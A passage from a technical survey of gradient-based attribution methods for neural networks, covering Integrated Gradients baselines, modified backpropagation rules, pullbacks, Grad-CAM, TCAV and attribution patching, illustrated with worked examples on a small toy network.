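According to a remark elsewhere in the survey, raw saliency satisfies sensitivity (a), but the example of Q contradicts this and agrees with the table. Raw saliency and SmoothGrad also lack completeness. This is a defect when a reader treats the map as a list of contributions, but not when the methods are used to measure sensitivity, because a rate of change has no total to divide up.

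### The baseline

Integrated Gradients meets every axiom in the table with any baseline, but its scores can change completely from one baseline to another. The most obvious problem comes from the factor xi − x′i, which gives a pixel a score of zero if it has the same value in the image and the baseline, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, for example, every pixel of a black ball on a white background scores zero for the prediction "ball".

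In the small network, the input (1, 0, 2) has x2 = 0, which we can treat as a black pixel. The margin is 4 and its derivative with respect to x2 is −5, so the network responds strongly to changes in that pixel.

| Baseline | Margin at baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

Making x2 bright in the baseline raises its score from 0 to 4, the same as x1's. Both baselines have a margin of zero and both sets of scores add up to 4, so neither the output at the baseline nor completeness gives a reason to prefer one baseline. In the first row, x2 is already dark in the baseline, so its darkness can receive credit only in the second row.

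A baseline should stand for the absence of information, which is hard to define. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. Zero is not a neutral value for this model, because a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. If a patient's record contained a zero, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would score blood sugar as irrelevant to that patient's risk.

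Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is near zero, but say this is not enough. Someone could slightly perturb a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, then use it as the baseline for an elephant photograph. The map would then contain traces of the microscope picture and the perturbation. They prefer a black image because it shows no object, though they concede that random noise also qualifies and that black may give cleaner-looking edges.

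The 2020 article compares four alternatives for images, each with a drawback:

- The most distant valid image differs from the input at every pixel, so no colour goes unseen. But it still contains a great deal of information about the photograph.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way that people find natural. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, and a large even surface gets little credit.
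- An image of uniformly random pixel values carries no picture, but some of its pixels will happen to match the input and score near zero.
- The input plus Gaussian noise has the same problem of accidental matches.

Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline correct, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. This is reasonable for a table of blood tests, where a doctor can choose a healthy patient as the reference. The argument is less convincing for photographs, because people who ask why a network detected a ball don't have a particular black or blurred image in mind.

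### Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP

If no single baseline is right, one can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, take the baselines from the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, is

EGi(x) = average of (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

over random training examples x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Suppose that the training data for the small network consist only of (0, 0, 0) and Q. For P, the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives (6, −2.1, −2.4), and the baseline Q gives (0, 0, −3), since only x3 differs. The average is (3, −1.05, −2.7). It sums to −0.75, which is P's margin of 1.5 minus the average baseline margin of 2.25. The total is negative because P favours A less than the average example does,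 so the question has changed from "why A?" to "why less A than usual?"

Running Integrated Gradients in full for each baseline would take as many backward passes as the number of baselines times the number of steps, which is the figure Sarpong and Commey list. Erion and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new baseline and a new α together for each backward pass. They used 100 draws for their published maps.

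They also compared the methods on synthetic data, using tests that keep or remove the input values a method marks as important. In one test of inputs marked as raising the output, Expected Gradients and Integrated Gradients scored almost the same (3.73 and 3.67), while plain gradients scored 0.10 and random scores 0.03. In the matching test that ignored signs, plain gradients scored 0.84, compared with 0.91 for Expected Gradients and 0.59 for random scores. Plain gradients identified many of the right inputs, but the sign of a derivative does not show whether an input's current value raises or lowers the output.

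Averaging over baselines reduces the blindness to one colour, because few pixels match all the baselines, but it introduces a different error. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Background pixels usually differ from those in random training photographs, so the factor xi − x′i is seldom small for them.

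GradientSHAP, as Sarpong and Commey define it, uses the same formula. It is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players, but its scores match Shapley values only in special cases.

### The path

Completeness holds for every smooth path between the baseline and the input because the total depends only on the end points, but each feature's share depends on the path. Changing x1, then x2, then x3 to get from (0, 0, 0) to P changes the margin by 6, −1.5 and −3 respectively. In the reverse order, the changes are 4.5 for x1, −1 for x2 and −2 for x3. Both sets of changes sum to 1.5.

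The Shapley value averages over all six such orders and gives (5.25, −1.25, −2.5). GradientSHAP with the single baseline (0, 0, 0) would give (6, −2.1, −2.4), the same as Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value takes a lot of computation for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input values, so a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and most of the inputs along the way mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline.

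Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight-line path by symmetry. If swapping two variables never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows the straight line guarantees this. The Shapley value also guarantees it, by averaging over many paths, but it can give different scores from Integrated Gradients. For the function min(x1, x2), with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

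Other path methods give up symmetry for cleaner maps. The straight line changes all pixels together, whereas *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the network's gradients to choose the order, changing the least important pixels first. On a photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. The method is still complete, but a cleaner map does not mean that it divides the total among the pixels more correctly than the straight line does.

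### From scores to a picture

Converting the scores to brightness involves several choices that can change what a viewer sees. One is how to combine the three scores of a colour pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value, the 2016 paper on saturation used the sum of the absolute values, and the 2020 article on baselines used the absolute value of the sum. A pixel with scores of 4, −3 and −1 for red, green and blue gets 4, 8 and 0 under these rules, while a pixel with scores of 2, 2 and 2 gets 2, 6 and 6. The first pixel is brighter than the second under the first two rules but black under the third.

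Besides hiding the signs, absolute values break completeness. At P the absolute Integrated Gradients scores sum to 10.5, seven times the margin. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether signed or absolute gradients work better depends on the images. In a collection of white digits on black, a positive gradient always means that more white ink would help, so the sign is informative. In ordinary photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign, and absolute values made clearer pictures. The sign of a contribution can also be informative. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the rims of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors negative ones, which they took as an indication that the network relies mainly on the boundaries. Absolute values would have hidden this difference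 by showing rim and interior as one bright spot.

A few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest. Scaling brightness to the highest score can therefore leave a map almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap scores at the 99th percentile. This makes the weaker pixels easier to see, but it also gives the top 1% the same brightness (about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image), even if some score many times higher than others.

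## Changing the backward pass

Some explanation methods keep the forward computation but replace the chain rule at some layers with their own rule for passing the signal backwards. These methods became popular because their maps look much cleaner than raw gradients.

### Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Let z be the sum inside a ReLU and R the signal that arrives at the unit from above. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write three methods as conditions for passing R on:

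- gradient: pass R if z > 0
- deconvolution: pass R if R > 0
- guided backpropagation: pass R if z > 0 and R > 0

When a condition fails, the unit passes zero. At P, the backward signal from the margin is 3 at h1 and −2 at h2. Both units are active, so the gradient keeps both values. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation replace the −2 with zero and give (6, −3, 0), which is the gradient of logit A alone. This removes the evidence for B, which is the reason for differentiating a margin. For logit B at Q, where h2 is inactive, guided backpropagation gives zeros, as the gradient does, but deconvolution gives (0, 2, 2).

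DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline and replaces each ReLU's slope with a ratio of finite changes, (h − h′)/(z − z′), where z is the sum inside the unit, h is its output, and primes mark values at the baseline. From the baseline (0, 0, 0) to P, the sum inside h2 rises from −1 to 1.5 and its output from 0 to 1.5, so the ratio is 0.6. Backpropagating with these ratios and multiplying by the change in each input gives (6, −2.1, −2.4). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because h2 is active on 60% of the straight path from the baseline to P. The two methods can differ in networks with more hidden layers.

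Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of a logit and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) · Rj

Here zij is the value of unit i times its weight into unit j. At P, x1 contributes 2 to h1 and x2 contributes −0.5, for a total of 1.5. The rule therefore splits logit A's 4.5 into 6 for x1 and −1.5 for x2. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that this rule gives the same result as gradient times input in any network built only from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Because the maps are noisy, many users prefer the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions. It assigns all 4.5 to x1 and nothing to x2, although raising x2 lowers logit A.

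The scores for the margin at P are as follows. The relevance rows start from 4.5 at logit A and −3 at logit B.

| Backward rule | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 6 | −5 | −2 |
| deconvolution and guided backpropagation | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 6 | −2.1 | −2.4 |
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | −2.5 | −4 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 4.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

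Nie and colleagues analysed guided backpropagation in a small, untrained convolutional network with random Gaussian weights. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image, and a final layer combines their outputs into logits. With enough filters, the map that guided backpropagation produces for any logit is approximately the input image.

The proof relies on averaging random filters. At each patch of the image, the condition z > 0 keeps only the filters whose dot product with the patch is positive. Random filters point in all directions, so the components perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the average of the remaining filters points along the patch itself. The condition R > 0 gives these filters positive weights, so they do not cancel each other. Adding up the patches then recovers the image, regardless of the class being explained. The plain gradient lacks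 the condition on R, so it mixes positive and negative weights and produces noise. Deconvolution lacks the condition on z and also produces noise, unless the network includes max-pooling. Max-pooling sends the signal back only to the unit with the largest value in each pool, which is usually active, so it does most of the selection that the condition on z would do.

Small filters make the effect strong. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A network without local filters did worse with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

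The argument is looser for trained networks. Filters in the first layer typically learn to detect edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map resembles an outline drawing. Nie and colleagues also argue that the neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 send back nearly the same picture, because their weights have similar distributions. They illustrate this with only two neurons, so the claim about trained networks depends mostly on experiments. In one, they compared maps for two random logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the gradient maps differed far more than the guided ones. In another, a small adversarial perturbation made VGG-16 label a panda "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. Replacing the trained weights of the last layers with random ones also left the guided map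 nearly unchanged.

### How relevance maps lose the later layers

The z⁺ rule fails for another reason. At each layer, it multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Sixt and colleagues prove this under mild conditions on the matrices.

A network with two units per layer can show how the maps for different classes become alike. Suppose that every layer turns relevance (a, b) into (0.7a + 0.4b, 0.3a + 0.6b), and that one class starts with (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60), which are still clearly different. After four layers they have (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433). Since programs rescale a map before displaying it, the viewer sees practically the same picture for both classes. The layers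 nearest the output, which produce the final classification, therefore have almost no effect on the map.

Real networks are finite, and their convolutions connect only neighbouring positions, so we can't tell from the theorem how far the maps converge in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence on a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each of 200 images, they sent random relevance vectors backwards through the network and checked whether they ended up pointing in the same direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules except basic LRP and DeepLIFT. On a photograph with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ maps for the two classes were almost identical.

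DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

The usual repairs help less than they seem to. One uses basic LRP in the final fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps then responded to the later layers, but mostly through changes in the brightness of whole regions, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged. Another repair subtracts a map for the remaining classes from the map for the chosen class, which magnifies the small difference that remains but doesn't restore what the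 earlier steps lost. Sixt and colleagues grant that some applications may not suffer. In brain scans, for example, local features can be enough to indicate Alzheimer's disease, and a scan seldom contains evidence for a competing class elsewhere.

In a later reply, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) accept much of this but dispute what it means. They show that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both delete terms in a way that brings the backward signal closer to the activations of the layer below. At P, the hidden values are (1.5, 1.5) and the signal is (3, −2), so their dot product is 1.5. Deleting the −2 raises it to 4.5. Repeating this layer by layer brings the map closer to the input, even when the weights are randomised. The paper also extends the image-recovery theorem to the z⁺ rule and to a wider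 class of random weights.

They conclude that these maps show which input information the network uses, not how important it is. This would explain why people find the maps readable and why the maps barely change when the network is given new weights. But their theorem also applies to an untrained network, which recovers the picture without using it for any sensible decision. A recognisable ear in such a map is therefore poor evidence that the trained network relied on the ear.

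### The pullback

Satkiewicz and colleagues change the backward pass for a different reason. In a linear model with output Wx, the weights themselves say how the output comes about, and Satkiewicz and colleagues want the equivalent for a deep network. They write the network as

f(x) = W(x)·x

where the matrix W(x) depends on the input. Each layer has such a matrix, made up of weights, ReLU gates, pooling choices or attention weights at their current values, and multiplying the layers' matrices gives W(x). Constant terms fit in if one appends an extra input that always equals 1. To select an output, let u be a vector such as (1, 0) for logit A or (1, −1) for the margin. Then

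u·f(x) = u·(W(x)x) = (W(x)ᵀu)·x

The vector W(x)ᵀu is the pullback of u. Apart from the constant, the rows of W(x) at P are (6, −3, 0) and (0, 2, 2), so the pullback of the margin is their difference, (6, −5, −2). Its dot product with P is −0.5, and adding the constant, 2, gives the margin of 1.5.

By the product rule, the gradient also contains a term for how W changes with x. This term is zero inside a linear piece of a ReLU network.

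With attention, however, the pullback can get the sign of an input's effect wrong. Suppose two tokens (patches of an image or pieces of text) have values x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, and the softmax of these values sets their weights. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output, the weighted sum of the values, is 1.76. The pullback holds the weights fixed and gives x1 a score of 0.12. The gradient is −0.09, because raising x1 also draws weight away from the larger value, so a slight increase in x1 lowers the output.

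Normalisation layers produce a similar gap. They divide their inputs by a measure of their overall size, so doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. The gradient correctly predicts no change, while the pullback keeps the divisor fixed and predicts that the output doubles. The pullback describes how the network builds its current output from the current input, but not, in general, what would happen if the input changed.

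### A softened gate

For a ReLU network, the exact pullback is just the gradient, so Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the gate, but only in the backward pass. Where the gradient multiplies the signal by 0 or 1, they multiply it by Φ(z/τ), the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z/τ. A unit just below its threshold then passes on part of the signal. They set the temperature τ to 0.6 and soften max-pooling similarly, by sharing the signal among the values in each window.

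At Q, the sums inside h1 and h2 are 1.5 and −0.3. The softened gates are Φ(2.5) = 0.994 and Φ(−0.5) = 0.309, and the gradient of the margin changes from (6, −3, 0) to about (5.96, −3.60, −0.62). Like SmoothGrad with enough noise, the method detects x3, but it needs only one backward pass.

The justification is also similar to SmoothGrad's. If the sums vary around their current values with a standard deviation of τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the average state of the gate. If the units also vary independently, as Satkiewicz and colleagues assume, multiplying these averages through the layers gives the average pullback. They consider this assumption less plausible for attention and normalisation layers, which they do not soften.

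The softened vector does not describe the model's own sensitivity to very small changes. Raising x3 by 0.2 at Q leaves the margin unchanged, whereas the score of −0.62 predicts a fall of 0.12. The vector does better for larger changes. Raising x3 by 1 lowers the margin by 1.4, while the softened score predicts a fall of 0.62 and the gradient predicts no change.

A more awkward problem is that the result of softening depends partly on the scale of the sums in a hidden layer. Suppose we multiply the sum inside h2 by 10 and divide the weight above it by 10. The network computes the same function as before, but the sum at Q is now −3, its gate Φ(−5) is practically zero, and the softened score for x3 disappears. Softening therefore violates implementation invariance. Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks apply before ReLU, limits the problem in practice by keeping these sums on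 comparable scales.

With one hidden layer, the softened vector is the exact gradient of a related network that replaces ReLU with a smooth version. With more layers this no longer holds, because the softened gates use values from the original forward pass, and in general no function has the resulting vectors as its gradient. It is safer to treat a softened map as a rough summary of nearby behaviour and to test it by changing the input.

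### PullbackAscent and the measurements

PullbackAscent follows the softened pullback instead of displaying it once. Each step moves the image by a fixed length in the direction v of the current softened pullback, then recomputes v:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · v/|v|

The method usually takes five steps with α = 20, and the explanation is the total change to the image. Every step would raise the chosen score if W stayed fixed, but W changes, so the method recomputes the direction at each step. At Q, a softened step towards class B immediately raises x3, which a gradient step would leave unchanged.

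After ten steps towards "ostrich" with the modified backward pass, recognisable necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that had contained no ostrich. Steps of the same length along the ordinary gradient mostly added noise. The modified images may look like counterfactuals, but nothing in this procedure keeps them realistic, whereas other methods use a generative model to do so.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, and a transformer, PVT. They replaced the gradient with the softened pullback in four procedures: a single map, ascent, SmoothGrad, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as the input. They compared the two versions of each procedure on five scores for each network, making 60 comparisons. Judged by 95% confidence intervals, the pullback was better in 46, worse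 in 7 and not clearly different in 7. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about three clear differences among 60.

The gains vary by metric. The pullback did better in all 12 comparisons on Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of replacing patches of the image. For ascent, it cut Infidelity by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet50, 3.3 on VGG11 and 2.8 on PVT. It also did better in all 12 comparisons on whether the map falls on the right object, and in 11 of 12 on stability under small input changes. On the two remaining scores, which correlate a map with the effects of altering pixels, it did better in only 11 of 24 comparisons and worse in seven, five of them on Monotonicity Correlation.

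These results depend heavily on the temperature τ. On ResNet50, the single gradient map had an Infidelity of 83.3, which softening reduced to 25.5 with τ = 0.3 and to 6.0 with τ = 0.6. The measure replaces whole patches, which is a large change, so it favors a rule that accounts for the network's behavior beyond the nearest gate. The lower scores do not show that the softened vector is a better derivative.

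PullbackAscent did worse on Random Logit, which correlates the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class. Lower values mean more class-specific maps. On ResNet50, PullbackAscent scored 0.212, compared with 0.002 for gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the method reuses features that several classes share, and reshapes the same parts of a picture towards whichever class is selected. The score also rises with the number of steps, from 0.005 after one step on VGG11 to 0.136 after five and 0.165 after ten.

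Their explanation is plausible, but the score would also rise if the method tended to redraw edges in the image regardless of class, as guided backpropagation does. The clearly different shapes that appear for "ostrich" and "mosque" are evidence against the method ignoring class completely. The near-zero score of gradient ascent is not in itself a good result, because two unrelated patterns of noise would also score near zero.

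### Versions for transformers

In a transformer, attention weights and normalisation both depend on the input, so one has to choose which parts of the computation to hold fixed. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of relevance propagation, adds rules for passing relevance through the softmax inside attention. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses the pullback approach. It splits each layer's derivative into the layer's current linear map and a term for how that map varies with the input, and keeps only the map.

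In a vision transformer this is not enough to give a clean picture, because the network cuts the image into square patches whose borders show up in the pullback as a grid. DAVE therefore rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the pullback and rotates the result back. It does this 50 times and averages the results. The object's features line up across the samples and remain in the average, while the grid lands at a different angle each time and averages out. DAVE then multiplies the average by the input.

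One test checks whether a map's highest point falls on the correct object. On the transformer DeiT-III, DAVE succeeded in 65.8% of cases, AttnLRP in 53.8% and gradient times input in 30.0%. SmoothGrad scored 31.5%, so adding noise to the input does not by itself explain DAVE's gain. On the older ViT-B, DAVE scored only slightly higher than AttnLRP, 60.2% to 58.4%. DAVE ranked third on ViT-B for the share of the map inside the object's bounding box, behind two earlier methods designed for transformers.

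Maps score well on these tests when they highlight objects, whether or not the network based its answer on the object. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns are part of the model's behaviour, but remove them because they vary little between images and so explain little about an individual prediction. This is a sensible trade-off for a user who wants to know why a particular picture received its label, but DAVE also removes the evidence a user would look for if they suspected that the network was sensitive to patch borders.

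In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) applies the same idea to text. A language model turns each input token into a vector and computes an output vector that determines the next token. Golden holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear parts of the activation functions at their values for the given input, then differentiates the output vector with respect to the token vectors. The resulting detached Jacobian has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the products reproduces the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

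The word "locally" in Golden's title can mislead, because the detached Jacobian reproduces the output only at the exact input for which Golden computed it, whereas a ReLU network is linear within some distance of an input. If the model has no constant terms, as is the case for many open language models, freezing the input-dependent coefficients of W(x)·x must give back the same output, so the small error confirms that the program froze everything it had to.

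A model can be frozen in more than one way. For the product x1·x2 at (2, 3), freezing x1 gives the linear map (0, 2), and freezing x2 gives (3, 0). Both reproduce the output of 6 but credit different inputs, and neither matches the gradient, which is (3, 2). Many language models contain such products, because one half of a layer multiplies the other. Golden freezes the half that contains the nonlinear function. This is convenient, but reproducing the output exactly does not show that this choice divides the credit correctly.

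Golden's more informative finding is that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does, which the freezing does not guarantee. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one", and the strongest input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear link to the prompt. The readable words suggest what the model was combining at that point. To find out whether the prediction depends on "Marin", one would still have to change the word and run the model again.

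## Gradients at hidden layers

The backward sweep from an output to the input passes through every hidden layer. A program that stops at one of them has the derivative of the output with respect to that layer's activations. In the small network, the gradient of the margin with respect to (h1, h2) is (3, −2) at both P and Q. The input gradient at Q is zero in x3 because h2 is inactive, but the hidden gradient shows that the margin would fall by 2 for each unit that h2 rose. It does not show which change to the input would make h2 rise.

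Stopping at a hidden layer is useful because people do not think in pixels. Late layers of an image network respond to larger things, such as parts of objects, and a person learns more from one score for "stripes" than from 150,528 scores for pixel values. But hidden units have no labels, and a concept may not have its own unit, since a network can store more concepts than it has units (superposition). Someone therefore has to say what a direction in the activations means. Four methods get this meaning from different sources.

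| Method | What multiplies the derivative | Where the meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | the activations of each channel | positions in the picture |
| TCAV | a direction learned from examples | the user's choice of examples |
| attribution patching | the difference between the activations on two inputs | the contrast between the two inputs |
| Jacobian lens | the activation itself | the words in the model's vocabulary |

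The scale of a hidden unit is arbitrary, so its gradient is hard to interpret on its own. The rescaling that disrupted the softened gate makes h2 ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, which also shrinks the derivative with respect to h2 from −2 to −0.2. The product of activation and derivative doesn't change, and at P it is −3 before and after the rescaling. Grad-CAM and attribution patching both use such products.

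### Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer holds a stack of grids, one per channel, and each grid records how strongly one learned feature occurs at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, because its features are the most advanced that still have positions. Their method first gives each channel k a weight, the average of the derivatives over all Z positions (i, j):

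αk = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i, j)

Here y is the logit of the chosen class and Ak is the grid of channel k. The map is then the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

map = ReLU(Σ αk · Ak)

For VGG-16, this produces a grid of 14 by 14 values, which a program enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Suppose the small network processes two positions of a picture and adds their logits. The left position contains Q, and the right contains (1, 0.5, 3.2), which the network would assign to class B if it were the only input. Across the two positions, channel h1 is (1.5, 1.5) and h2 is (0, 2.7). If y is the margin A − B, the channel weights are 3 and −2, so the weighted sum is 4.5 on the left and 4.5 − 5.4 = −0.9 on the right. The ReLU turns these into (4.5, 0), so the map highlights only the left position.

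Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a counterfactual variant, which reverses the sign of the gradient before averaging. In the example, the weights become −3 and 2, the weighted sum becomes (−4.5, 0.9), and the map highlights the right-hand position. Setting both units there to zero would raise the margin from 3.6 to 4.5. The variant therefore marks regions whose removal should favour the class. Despite its name, it does not produce a counterfactual image, and one would have to test whether the network responds as predicted to a photograph without that region.

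In this example the averaging loses nothing, because each channel has the same derivative at both positions. Many networks have further layers that treat positions differently. If increasing a channel's activation on the left raises the class score and increasing it on the right lowers the score equally, the derivatives average to zero and the channel disappears from the map, however much it affected the answer.

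When used to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error rate of 56.5% for the network's first guess, compared with 61.1% for pixel gradients and 57.2% for CAM, an older method that requires a special architecture and retraining. A map can locate an object well without faithfully explaining the network's output, so Selvaraju and colleagues also masked patches of 2,510 images and measured how much each mask changed the class score. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak, and its ranking of regions often differed from the effects of masking them.

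Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues is more ambiguous than they suggest. They perturbed a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one below 10⁻¹⁶. The maps for the two animals still highlighted them. They count this as robustness, which it is for someone who wants to locate the cat. But a map that highlights the cat both before and after the perturbation cannot explain why the network's answer changed.

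The method was more useful in diagnosing a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, and its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement was stronger evidence than the maps that the original network had relied on gender.

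### Directions learned from examples

Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image support a prediction, but not which features of those parts matter. A bright patch on a zebra could reflect its stripes, outline or colour. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which lets the user test directly whether stripes influence the prediction.

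The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine represented the concept. The network turns every picture into a vector of activations at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of vectors. The concept vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the striped side. The sensitivity of a class to the concept, for one input x, is the derivative along that direction:

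S(x) = (gradient of the class logit with respect to the activations at x) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures of the class for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" means that, for 90% of the zebra pictures, a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit. The score describes a whole class, while a saliency map describes a single picture.

The score depends only on the sign of S at each input, not on its size. Suppose a concept vector in the small network is (0.6, 0.8), and take the margin as the output. Then S = 3 · 0.6 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.2. The hidden gradient is the same for every input, so S is positive everywhere and the score is 1, as it would be if S were 20. Turning the vector by seven degrees, to about (0.5, 0.87), makes S about −0.24 and the score 0. So a weak effect can produce an extreme score, and a slightly different set of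 example pictures can reverse it.

Any two groups of pictures yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They discard concepts that fail. The test guards against directions that depend on which random pictures were chosen, but a concept can pass by having a consistent sign even if it matters little to the class.

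On two widely used image networks, the method confirmed some expected links, such as red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. But its results depend heavily on the example pictures used to define a concept. Kim and colleagues learned a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the executives' suits and ties. The researchers chose the label "CEO", but the vector represented whatever distinguished those pictures from random ones, which apparently included the clothes. A high score for this concept could therefore reflect the network's sensitivity to suits.

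TCAV also inherits the problem of functions shared by all the logits, which differentiating a margin avoids.

### Attribution patching

Researchers often want to know which internal component of a language model produced a behaviour, and they can test this with activation patching. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should continue with "Spain", and a reference prompt that names Beijing instead. They run the model on both, then run the first prompt again while overwriting one component's activation with its value from the reference run. The change in the score for "Spain" is that component's effect.

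Each component needs its own run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (reference activation − original activation) · ∂score/∂activation

This is the first-order Taylor formula with the difference between the two activations as the step. In the small network, with Q as the original input and P as the reference, patching h2 raises its activation from 0 to 1.5. The derivative of the margin with respect to h2 is −2, so the estimated change in the margin is −3. The measured change is the same, since the margin falls from 4.5 to 1.5 when h2 is patched.

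The estimate fails if we patch the sum inside h2 instead, before the ReLU. That sum rises from −0.3 to 1.5, and the margin again falls by 3. But the derivative of the margin with respect to the sum is zero at Q, so the estimated effect is 0. If we swap the two inputs, making P the original and Q the reference, the estimate is 3.6 and the true effect is 3. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after their nonlinear function for this reason.

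They cannot avoid the problem in the same way for attention. A transformer computes attention weights by comparing a query from one token with keys from the others and passing the scores through softmax. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.993. If the patch lowers the first score to 0, the weight falls by 0.493. The derivative at the original scores is 0.0066, so a linear estimate gives a fall of 0.033, about a fifteenth of the real change.

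### The AtP\* corrections

Kramár and colleagues call their corrected version AtP\*. Its first correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses a linear estimate only for what comes after:

estimated effect = (patched attention weights − original weights) · ∂score/∂(attention weights)

In the example, this uses the true change of −0.493 instead of −0.033. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

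The second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient slightly overestimates the indirect effect as −10, the estimated total is 0 and the component disappears from the list. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for every layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, then adds up the absolute estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

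Suppose the component in the example is in layer 3 of a ten-layer model and its indirect effect runs through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives an estimate of 10, blocking layer 3 removes the component's own path and gives 0, and the other eight passes give 0 as before. GradDrop returns 10/9, or about 1.1. This is close to the true total of 1 only by coincidence, but the component is back on the list.

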